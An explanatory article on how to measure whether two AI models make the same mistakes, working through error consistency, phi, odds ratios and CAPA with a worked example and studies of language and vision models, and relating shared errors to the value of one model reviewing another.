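# Measuring behavioral similarity and independence between AI models

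## What it means for two models to be alike, and to be independent

Behavioral similarity is the degree to which two AI models respond to the same inputs in the same way. Engineers have long measured it when combining several classifiers into one system. The need to measure it has become more pressing now that language models check one another's work. A check by a second model helps only where that model does not make the same mistakes as the first, and similarity measures are used to estimate how much their mistakes overlap.

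Such checks are now ordinary products. In April 2026, GitHub launched Rubber Duck, a review agent in its Copilot command-line tool that has a GPT model, made by OpenAI, review the plans and code of a Claude model, made by Anthropic. By May, Claude also reviewed GPT's work (GitHub, 2026). According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, GPT drafts reports in the company's research assistant and Claude reviews them before delivery. GitHub explained at the launch that a model reviewing its own work has "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". It is reasonable to hope that a reviewer from another developer has different blind spots, but the only way to find out is to compare where the two models fail.

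Model B's approval of model A's answer is evidence that the answer is right only if B approves less often when A is wrong. The larger that difference, the stronger the evidence. An exact copy of A that always gives A's answer will approve everything A produces, so its approval carries no information, however accurate A is. A less accurate model that makes different mistakes can be a more informative checker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that agreement mixes joint correctness with shared error, and someone who sees only the agreement cannot tell which occurred.

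### The two-by-two table

Distinguishing similarity from independence requires a set of items with known answers. An item may be a question, a claim to judge or a program to review. For each model and item, an error indicator is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Two models therefore have four possible joint outcomes on any item, and a two-by-two table counts how often each occurs. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) bases its pairwise measures on this table, as do most of the scores now used for language models.

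Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 four-option questions. A is wrong on 100, B is wrong on 50, and both are wrong on 30.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| **A wrong** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The accuracies of the two models determine only the total number of errors each makes. If A makes 100 errors and B makes 50, the number of joint failures could be anything from 0, if B fails only where A succeeds, to 50, if A also fails on every item that B gets wrong. Once the number of joint failures is known, the other three cells follow by subtraction, but a leaderboard of accuracies doesn't include it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models with 50% accuracy that fail on completely different items, so one is right whenever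 the other is wrong.

Because the test has four options, A and B may have picked the same wrong option or different ones on the 30 questions they both failed, and the table doesn't show which. If they picked different ones, anyone comparing their answers would at least notice that one of the models must be wrong.

### Independence, with and without a third factor

Two events are statistically independent when knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. For the errors of two models this comes to a simple product:

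P(A wrong and B wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong)

In the example, A's error rate is 10% and B's is 5%, so independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of items, or 5 out of 1,000. Chance would typically move that count by about two in either direction, which would not explain a count of 30. Gorbett and colleagues use the same error rates to show that joint failure can differ tenfold between pairs of models that look identical on a leaderboard. Both models fail on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent, but they can fail together on as many as 5%.

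Independence is a reference point here, not the best case. If B failed less often where A failed than elsewhere, their errors would be negatively correlated. Joint failures would drop below 5, perhaps to none, and B would be a better checker for A.

When two models fail together more often than the product of their error rates predicts, the reason is often that something else affects both, such as the difficulty of the questions. Suppose 125 of the 1,000 questions are hard and 875 are easy. A gets 60% of the hard questions wrong (75) and B gets 40% wrong (50). A makes its other 25 errors on the easy questions, where B makes none. If the errors are independent within each group, both models fail on 125 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 30 of the hard questions and none of the easy ones. These totals match the table above, so the table is compatible with two models whose errors are related only through question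 difficulty. In the pooled data, a question that A gets wrong is more likely to be a hard one, so B is more likely to get it wrong too.

Errors of this kind are conditionally independent given difficulty. The definition repeats the product rule inside each level of the third factor:

P(A wrong and B wrong | difficulty) = P(A wrong | difficulty) × P(B wrong | difficulty)

The third factor can be as fine-grained as the individual item. For example, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), repeated answers from one model are independent given the item but strongly correlated across items.

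This explanation doesn't help a person who relies on B to check A, because there are still 30 items on which A is wrong and B doesn't have the right answer. If difficulty explains the whole excess, replacing B with an equally accurate model from another developer may gain little, since the hard questions may well be hard for that model too. Researchers disagree on whether the independence baseline, the amount of joint failure to expect from unrelated errors, should adjust for difficulty.

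Philosophers of voting have studied the same question, because theorems about the wisdom of crowds need voters who err independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, argue that opinions which do not influence each other are independent only after one conditions on all their common causes, and that an argument about correct majorities must also condition on the true state of affairs. They call the common causes and the true state together "the problem", which may be easy or hard. When every witness lies, for example, nearly every juror goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a tension between independence and competence, because conditioning on more facts makes independence more plausible but also makes it more likely that some of the resulting groups contain cases on which people are mostly wrong. In the invented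 example, errors are independent within the 125 hard questions, but A gets most of those questions wrong.

Conditioning can also create dependence where there was none. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine two secret agents, each watching one of two suspects who will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. The agents cannot communicate, and their opinions are independent. If we learn that no meeting took place and that the first agent had expected one, we can infer that the first suspect went out and the second stayed in, so the second agent probably expected no meeting. The same could happen with two models that each read a different half of a document, so a claim that they are independent is unclear unless it specifies what is held fixed.

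### Separate training is something else

When a company speaks of an independent reviewer, it usually means a model with a different origin. This is causal independence, which depends on who trained the model, on what data, and whether either model influenced the other, whereas statistical independence depends on the pattern of errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "tempting mistake" to infer statistical independence from causal independence. Voters in a secret ballot do not affect one another, but they have seen the same evidence, share a language and concepts, and may be sitting in the same noisy room. If one of them errs, it is more likely that these common causes were misleading, and therefore more likely that the others erred too.

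Several shared causes can make two language models fail on the same questions. Companies that share no code may still train on much of the same public text, including its misconceptions. A badly worded question can mislead both models. A wrong answer key also produces joint failures, because two models that both give the true answer will both be marked wrong.

Errors can also diverge when models are not trained separately. In boosting, an old method for building a team of classifiers, each new member trains on data that gives extra weight to the items earlier members got wrong. The second classifier's training thus depends directly on the first's errors, and this dependence pushes their errors apart. Kuncheva and Whitaker cite much work that sought negatively correlated outputs by changing the classifiers' training data or settings. The way a task is posed can also affect whether errors coincide,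 even without retraining. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports that a single model makes coinciding errors less often when it translates a requirement into two different formal languages than when it translates it twice into the same one.

So separate training is a reason to expect fewer shared errors, but I would not claim more than that. A user of the checker needs the table itself, and separate training is only evidence about what the table contains.

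### Shared truth and shared error

In the example, A and B are both right on 880 questions. This shows almost no resemblance between them, because two models with these accuracies and independent errors would both be right on 855. Each question has one right answer, so models that are good at finding it will give the same answer.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a trial. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, that raises the probability that he is guilty, and therefore the probability that another competent juror thinks so too. Their opinions are correlated because both respond to the truth. Similarly, if two models' answers were unconditionally independent, at least one model's answers would ordinarily be unrelated to the facts. A model used as a checker should therefore make its errors independently of the model it checks.

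*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so that a pair does not appear more alike merely because both answered correctly. Editors of old manuscripts have long used a similar rule. To work out which copies of a text descend from which, they rely on errors that the copies share, as the University of Helsinki's *Common errors method* explains. Copies that share only original readings need not be closely related, since the source already contained those readings. The shared error must also be one that two scribes could not easily have made separately. The same condition applies to models, because some wrong options on a test are so plausible that unrelated models will choose them. A shared error is better evidence that two models are related than a shared correct answer is, but it is not proof. For a user who wants model A's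 mistakes caught, whether the models are related is secondary, because a mistake that both make gets through even if they make it for unrelated reasons.

### Outputs and internals

All of this concerns functional similarity, the likeness of what two models output. Representational similarity is the likeness of their activations, the numbers that each network's layers compute on the way to an answer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey both in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* and warn that neither can substitute for the other. Two models may produce the same outputs from dissimilar activations, and similar activations may still lead to different outputs. But if the outputs clearly differ, the activations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes entirely from the final step that turns activations into an answer.

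Activations are also harder to compare than answers, because the third number in a layer doesn't have the same meaning in every model, as option C does. One model's activations may match another's perfectly after a rotation, so researchers have to decide which transformations to ignore before comparing them.

A checker catches or misses an error through its output, so functional similarity matters more directly for checking than similarity of internal mechanisms. Goel and colleagues adopt an argument from earlier work on image classifiers that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. If so, similar mistakes could be a sign of similar mechanisms. Klabunde and colleagues, however, expect no general correlation between scores for functional similarity and scores for internal similarity. They also point out that high functional similarity on one set of inputs may only mean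 that the inputs were easy.

### What one has to know to measure it

The choice of measure often depends on what data is available. Functional measures generally require only sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, so they work on commercial models whose developers don't release the weights (the learned numbers that define the network). Representational measures require the activations, which in practice means having the weights.

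| What one records | What it allows | Access to the models | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Comparison of wording and content; behavioral fingerprints, which identify a model or its family by its outputs | Queries | Not needed |
| The chosen answer | Agreement rate, the share of items with the same answer | Queries | Not needed |
| Right or wrong | The two-by-two table and scores built on it, including those that correct for chance | Queries | Needed |
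| A probability for each option | Scores that take account of confidence | Queries, if the developer exposes probabilities | Needed to correct for accuracy |
| Activations | Representational similarity | Usually the weights | Not needed for the comparison itself |

A model's probabilities contain information that its chosen answer does not. Goel and colleagues describe one model that assigns probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to two options, and another that assigns 0.51 and 0.49. The models choose different answers even though their probabilities are nearly identical. If one model instead assigns 0.99 and 0.01 and the other assigns 0.51 and 0.49, they choose the same answer, although the second is close to guessing.

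The requirement in the last column, known answers (labels), is the hardest to meet. Labels are plentiful for published tests but scarce in the settings where people most want a second model's opinion, because someone who already had the answers would hardly need the check. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. They give each model both a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both is wrong at least once, which can be detected without labels. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The method misses pairs of claims where both models accept the false one and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones.

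## Error consistency: failing on the same items more than chance predicts

The easiest number to compute from a two-by-two table is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. For A and B that is 880 + 30 out of 1,000, or 91%. Two unrelated models with the same accuracies would come close to 91%, so this figure alone is weak evidence that A and B are similar.

### Why raw agreement misleads

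Raw agreement, the share of items that two models both get right or both get wrong, rises with accuracy above 50% even when the models' errors are independent. If two such models are each right 90% of the time, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. At 50% accuracy, they agree on 25% + 25% = 50%. At 95% accuracy, they agree on 90.5%, as Athreya and Malladi (2026) note in *More Accurate, Less Human*. A ranking of model pairs by raw agreement would therefore largely be a ranking by accuracy.

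A rare label also inflates raw agreement. In *Same question, different history* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each sorted the same 62,096 model responses into two categories and agreed on 97% of them. But one category covered only about 5% of the responses, so two annotators who assigned it at random at that rate would agree about 90% of the time. Corrected for chance, the two models' agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

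### From Cohen's kappa to error consistency

That correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for two people who sort the same cases into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the agreement in excess of chance, and the denominator is the largest excess that chance leaves room for. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied the formula to whether each answer was right or wrong, instead of to the answers themselves, and named the result error consistency. Observed agreement is then the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement follows from the two accuracies, p(A) and p(B):

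expected = p(A) × p(B) + (1 − p(A)) × (1 − p(B))

In the example, the agreement expected by chance is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. Error consistency is therefore (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.05 / 0.14, or about 0.36. Independent errors would give a score of 0, and a score of 1 means the two models fail on exactly the same items. A negative score means the models agree less often than chance predicts.

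Athreya and Malladi show that the score is a rescaled covariance. For two models, the covariance of the error indicators is the joint failure rate minus the product of the error rates, here 0.030 − 0.005 = 0.025. Doubling this and dividing by 0.14 gives 0.36 again. When the accuracies are fixed, the score therefore depends only on the number of joint failures. With A's and B's accuracies, the score is 0 at 5 joint failures and rises by about 0.014 with each additional one.

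The independence baseline here uses only the models' accuracies and doesn't account for question difficulty. The two models whose errors were related only because both found the same 125 questions hard also score 0.36.

### Image classifiers and people

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures as people. They used responses from ten people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Sixteen standard networks classified the same pictures, and the score compared the results picture by picture. People and networks both get about 96% of ordinary photographs right, which leaves few errors to compare, so the main experiments used altered images. These were 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.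 On cue conflict images, the shape counts as the right answer.

| Pair, on cue conflict images | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and a person (average) | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person (average) | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S's developers based its design on the brain and presented it as the best current model of part of the primate visual system. But its errors were far more similar to those of ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, than to a person's.

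In all three experiments with altered images, networks were more consistent with one another than people were. The highest score, 0.793, was between two networks of different design, with 121 and 18 layers. All the networks were trained on the same photo collection, ImageNet, so a different architecture was evidently not enough to produce different errors. Geirhos and colleagues remarked that combining such networks may help less than hoped, because combining helps more when the networks err independently.

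They also ask whether networks and people use the same strategy. They treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since two different strategies can fail on the same inputs.

### Unequal accuracies cap the score

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), who include two of the score's three inventors, criticize the score in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, starting with how it handles perfect models. If both models get everything right, expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero. If only one is perfect, the score is 0 however accurate the other is. A checker that made no mistakes on the test would therefore get the same score as one whose mistakes were independent of the other model's, even though the perfect checker would catch every error.

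Unequal accuracies are a more common problem, because they keep the maximum score below 1. Suppose that all 50 of B's errors fall among A's 100. B is then as poor a checker of A as its accuracy permits. The two models match on 950 of the 1,000 items, and the score is (0.95 − 0.86) / 0.14, or about 0.64, the highest possible at these accuracies. If B fails only where A succeeds, the score is about −0.07, the lowest possible. The 0.36 in the example is therefore more than halfway from independence (0) to the worst possible case (0.64), which is easy to miss if the scale is assumed to run to 1.

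Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a cap from the accuracy gap d alone:

error consistency ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

If two models' accuracies differ by 0.05, their error consistency can be at most 0.90, and they can reach that value only if one accuracy is as far above 50% as the other is below it. The same gap lowers the maximum much more when both accuracies are near 100%, which is why A and B can reach at most 0.64.

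In two of the 2020 experiments, large accuracy gaps between people and networks capped kappa at low values. On line drawings, people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 scored 14%, and a pair with those accuracies cannot have a kappa above 0.05. On cue conflict images, the averages were 78% and 18%, which caps kappa at about 0.12, so the observed 0.068 is more than half the maximum. The low scores in these experiments are weak evidence that networks fail on different pictures from people, because they mostly reflect the networks failing on far more pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had derived such limits and wrote that kappa corrects for accuracy without being independent of it, but their headline comparison did not adjust for these limits.

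Qian and colleagues also doubt the high scores between networks. The networks chose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the 2020 experiment averaged the probabilities of related classes to get the 16 categories. On line drawings, this step pushed the networks toward the same few categories. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on each network's activations, accuracy rose and the consistency between networks fell. The original procedure therefore inflated the result for scientists comparing networks. But a bias that two systems share causes shared errors even if it comes from the way their answers are read out, so someone choosing one system to check another needs a score that covers the whole system as it will run.

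### Reading the score as copying

Klein and colleagues offer a way to give the number a concrete meaning. Imagine that B copies A's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of items and otherwise produces an independent result with the same accuracy as A. The two match on every copied item and at the chance rate on the rest:

observed = copied + (1 − copied) × expected

Subtracting the expected agreement from the observed agreement leaves copied × (1 − expected), and dividing by (1 − expected) leaves the copied fraction. Two equally accurate models would therefore have an error consistency of 0.36 if one copied 36% of its results from the other. Copying is only a way to interpret the number and to simulate data, and neither model needs to have seen the other's answers.

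When the two models' accuracies differ, the score equals the copied fraction multiplied by a factor that reflects the mismatch and depends on which model copies. In the example, a score of 0.36 corresponds to B copying 28% of its results from A, or to A copying 53% from B. The factor is 1 if the model being copied is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that experimenters comparing models with people choose images on which people are right about half the time.

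### How uncertain the score is

The number of joint failures is usually small, so a few items can change the score substantially. Klein and colleagues measure this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws items from the test at random, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the confidence interval. For A and B, a standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.46. If the test had 160 items in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.1 to 0.6.

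Simulations in the same work show intervals about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. When accuracy is close to 100% and the test is small, the estimates are also too low on average, because one of the models makes no errors in some of the redrawn sets, and those sets score 0. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 items and aiming for an accuracy around 75%, and certainly no more than 90%. B's accuracy of 95% is above that limit. The advice is hard to follow when comparing strong models on an established test, where accuracies above 90% are common.

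They then recalculated two published comparisons. The Model-VS-Human benchmark of 2021 compares 52 networks with small groups of people on images altered in 17 ways. Its main finding, that people are more consistent with one another than networks are with people, still holds. Its ranking of the networks is only approximate. It correlates on average at 0.88 with the rankings from resampled data, but every network's interval overlaps with those of its neighbors. Brain-Score, which ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, uses the same human data for one of its components. On that component, a network trained on images paired with text stays first, but any of the others in the top ten could be second.

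Confidence intervals account for chance in which images were chosen, but not for the cap that differing accuracies place on the score. People's accuracies are closer to one another's than to the networks', so part of the remaining gap was to be expected. *LAION-C* (2025) later also found a gap on unfamiliar images, with scores between people and models ranging from 0.15 to 0.45.

The newest models have narrowed the gap between human-model and human-human error consistency. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 vision models on 80 silhouettes and compared their answers with public responses from ten people. Error consistency between pairs of people averaged 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people as people are with one another. Across all 45 models,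 the rank correlation between accuracy and consistency with people was only 0.38. Eighty images are far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, so the ranking of individual models is unreliable. But the accurate models varied widely in their consistency with people, which is good evidence that accuracy does not determine which items a model gets wrong.

### Phi, the correlation of errors

Many papers report an error correlation instead. Phi is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to two variables that take only the values 0 and 1, here the error indicators. With error rates e(A) and e(B), it is

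phi = (joint failure rate − e(A) × e(B)) / √( e(A) × (1 − e(A)) × e(B) × (1 − e(B)) )

For A and B this is 0.025 / 0.065, or about 0.38. The numerator is the same covariance as before, so phi and error consistency always have the same sign. They are equal when the two models have the same accuracy, and otherwise phi is a little further from zero.

Phi has a cap too. Olivier and Bell (2013) point out in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* that it can cover its full range only under very restrictive conditions. It can reach 1 only when the error rates are equal, and with A's and B's error rates it cannot exceed 0.69. They also note that phi and kappa become identical once each is divided by its own maximum. In the example, 0.38 / 0.69 and 0.36 / 0.64 both come to 0.56. This means that A and B have 25 more joint failures than independence predicts, out of a possible 45 more.

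Olivier and Bell prefer the odds ratio, whose maximum does not depend on the error rates. When A is wrong, the odds that B is also wrong are 30 to 70, and when A is right, the odds that B is wrong are 20 to 880, so the odds ratio is about 19. If all of B's errors were on items that A also got wrong, the odds ratio would be infinite, while error consistency would be 0.64 and phi would be 0.69.

Statisticians disagree about which score to use. Geirhos and colleagues leave out phi because they don't consider correlation a suitable measure of agreement. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews Correlation Coefficient (MCC) is More Informative Than Cohen's Kappa*, recommend phi, which machine learning calls MCC, but for comparing one classifier with the truth rather than two models with each other. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* classes both kappa and phi as measures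 of association, which test whether the two results are related. Agreement in the strict sense depends only on whether matches outnumber mismatches. They do for almost any two accurate models, so association is more useful to measure here. The choice between kappa and phi makes little difference in practice, provided that both accuracies appear next to the score, because readers need them to work out the cap.

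### Different mistakes count as agreement

Both scores are calculated from the two-by-two table, so they count two different wrong answers as a match. Two models that fail on the same half of a test have an error consistency of 1, even if they never give the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models that are always wrong in different ways, and assign them an error consistency of 1. Strictly, the formula is undefined in that case, because expected agreement is 1.

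A person who investigates every disagreement between A and B would examine all 100 of A's errors if the two models chose different wrong options on all 30 of their joint failures, but only 70 if they chose the same wrong option each time. Error consistency is 0.36 and phi is 0.38 in both cases, because neither score records which wrong answer each model gave. CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), Goel and colleagues' extension of error consistency, includes this information and so can distinguish the two cases.

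## Choosing the same wrong answer

Suppose A and B chose the same wrong option on 24 of the 30 questions they both failed. Someone who compares their answers will find 96 disagreements to investigate. The other 904 answers match, and the comparison doesn't show which 24 of them are wrong.

About 2.7% of the matching answers are therefore wrong. Agreement is still informative, because A alone is wrong on 10% of the questions, but it is much weaker evidence than if the models' errors were unrelated. With unrelated errors, both models would be wrong on about 5 questions. If each picked at random among the three wrong options, they would match on fewer than 2 of those, and only 0.2% of matching answers would be wrong. A user who assumes unrelated errors underestimates the chance that a matching answer is wrong by a factor of almost 14.

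The models' confidence may not expose these cases either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that in a small exploratory test on 46 hard science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude were highly confident on the questions they both got wrong.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

The simplest measure is the agreement rate when both models are wrong, which is the number of items on which they give the same wrong answer divided by the number on which both are wrong. For A and B it is 24/30, or 0.8. If each model picked at random among the wrong options, the rate would be 1/(k − 1) for questions with k options, which is one third here.

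Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg applied this measure to two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Stanford's HELM includes many commercial models, and Hugging Face's covers models with downloadable weights.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042, with four options | 12,032, mostly with ten options |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.60 | 0.42 |
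| Chance level | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Pairs above the chance level | 97.5% | 100% |

Some pairs agreed far more often than average. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

The rate does not depend on how often two models fail together. A pair that shares 5 failures and gives the same wrong answer on 4 of them also scores 0.8, but lets through 4 errors instead of 24. Evaluators therefore have to report the joint failure rate as well.

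Kim and colleagues used regression to test which pairs of models agree most. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than the developer. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the regression predicts the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong. The prediction rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. A shared developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, the developer mattered more than accuracy. A shared developer adds 7 points and a shared base architecture adds 8, while moving both models from one standard deviation below average accuracy to one above raises the prediction only from 39% to 45%. Models of similar size also agreed more. The tiny standard errors overstate the precision of these results, because the 60,726 pairs in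 the Hugging Face regression come from only 349 models.

The third dataset consists of ratings, so it has no wrong options to choose. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies, and higher for models whose ratings followed the human ones more closely. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, which shift both models' differences in the same direction.

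Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors affect job applicants. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. Even with 20 firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews, whereas random rankings would leave out fewer than 1%. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the rejections were not necessarily all mistakes.

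Agreement is most directly mistaken for correctness when one model's answers are used to grade another's. Graded against B's answers, A would score 90.4%, slightly above its true 90%. If their errors were unrelated, A would score only 85.7%, because B's mistakes would count against it. B graded against A's answers would also score 90.4%, well below its true 95%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

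### How CAPA is calculated

CAPA keeps the formula of error consistency, but Goel and colleagues changed the definitions of observed and chance agreement.

For one question, the chance that models A and B agree is the chance that they would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. This equals A's probability for each option times B's probability for the same option, summed over all the options. Observed agreement is the average of this chance over all questions.

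Chance agreement has two parts. Let m(A) and m(B) be the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. Two unrelated models would both choose the correct option with probability m(A) × m(B), and both choose wrong options with probability (1 − m(A)) × (1 − m(B)). CAPA assumes that each model spreads its error probability evenly over the k − 1 wrong options, so two wrong answers match with probability 1/(k − 1):

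chance = m(A) × m(B) + (1 − m(A)) × (1 − m(B)) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Goel and colleagues spread the errors evenly across the wrong options because the order of options in a multiple-choice test is arbitrary. Option C on one question is unrelated to option C on the next, so how often a model picks C, which Cohen's original kappa would use, is not meaningful.

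If the probabilities are unavailable, the chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0. Observed agreement is then the ordinary agreement rate, and m(A) is A's accuracy. In the example, observed agreement is 0.880 + 0.024 = 0.904. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.857. CAPA is therefore 0.047 / 0.143, or about 0.33. The score for other numbers of matching wrong answers is as follows:

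| Same wrong option, out of 30 joint failures | Agreement when both are wrong | CAPA | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

CAPA is positive even in the first row, where the models never give the same wrong answer, because they are both right more often than independent models with the same accuracies would be. A CAPA score alone therefore does not show how many errors someone would miss by comparing the two models' answers. With only two options, there is only one wrong answer, so CAPA calculated from chosen answers equals error consistency.

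CAPA can change considerably when it is calculated from the probabilities models give each answer instead of the answers they choose. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, giving the right answer a probability of 0.6 on half of them and 0.4 on the other half. An exact copy always chooses the same answers, so CAPA is 1 when calculated from chosen answers. With probabilities, observed agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and chance agreement is 0.50, so CAPA is only 0.04. The lower score is appropriate if the models draw their answers at random, because two draws from nearly even probabilities often differ. The version based on chosen answers is more relevant if a checker always gives its most likely answer.

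### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve. They used answers from 130 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard to two benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. To compare models of similar accuracy, they sorted them by accuracy into five buckets and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its bucket. They included only pairs from different developers, because a company may train one of its models from another.

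Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It rose in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks, although each of those tasks has at most 250 questions. The result agrees with that of Kim and colleagues, but the two studies are not independent because they draw on the same leaderboard.

Confidence cannot fully explain the rise in CAPA. More capable models might be more confident, which would raise CAPA when it is calculated from probabilities, but the version based on chosen answers also rose, as did error consistency. Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, showed no trend and varied widely. This is a little puzzling because the measure doesn't correct for accuracy, so it should make accurate models look closer.

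Goel and colleagues looked into three possible explanations:

- **Difficulty.** They grouped questions by the share of models that answered correctly. Average CAPA was similar across the groups and slightly higher for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain much of the trend. But this average combines models of all abilities, so it is only an indirect test of whether the trend would remain at a fixed difficulty. Later re-analyses model the difficulty of each item directly.
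- **Instruction tuning.** This is additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models, perhaps because developers use similar data for this step.
- **Architecture.** Almost all current language models are transformers. Falcon3 Mamba is built differently, so Goel and colleagues compared it with transformers of similar size and accuracy. After instruction tuning, its CAPA was 0.07 with Llama and 0.06 with Mistral, while a Falcon3 transformer scored 0.17 and 0.16 with the same two models.

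The paper concluded that a different architecture may not be enough to make models diverse, partly because Falcon3 Mamba was still more similar to its transformer sibling (0.11) than to the outside models. However, Falcon3 Mamba was less than half as similar to the outside models as its sibling was, which suggests that architecture does matter, though one Mamba model is very little evidence.

Newer models also share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares models that judge which of two responses is better, so two judges that are both wrong have made the same choice. On the test set RewardBench, the error correlation between frontier judges from different providers averaged 0.42, about the same as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). Between a frontier judge and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07. Knowing the providers of frontier judges therefore did little to predict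 which would err together on RewardBench, and a weaker open-weight model might have been a more independent second opinion. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier judges lost most of their accuracy advantage over the open-weight judges. Errors were still more strongly correlated within a group of GPT, Claude and Grok judges than among the open-weight judges, but the correlation within a group of Gemini judges (0.32) was close to that of the open-weight judges (0.29).

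Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure covers all the models that failed a question rather than pairs of models, so it is not directly comparable with the 60% on HELM. They also found that models cluster by ability more than by provider, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. But they used raw agreement for this, so accuracy alone could explain part of the grouping.

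Both results fit the trend of 2025, but neither study repeats the comparison across a hundred or more models at different levels of ability.

### Some wrong options attract everyone

The chance levels so far assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Test writers try to avoid this by basing wrong options on common misconceptions. Two unrelated models may therefore both choose the same wrong option for the same reason that many students do.

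*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared ten models with students on 3,202 four-option questions. When a model chose a wrong letter, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. The rate was 39% to 44% when the models scored the text of each option without being shown the others.

The largest model chose the students' first, second and third most common wrong answers in 59%, 25% and 16% of its errors. When both were wrong, two unrelated models with these preferences would choose the same option roughly 44% of the time. This estimate is low because the percentages are averages, and on some questions one wrong option will be much more tempting than average. So part of the gap between one third and the 60% on HELM probably comes from the questions rather than from any special resemblance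 between models, though the two sets of questions differ.

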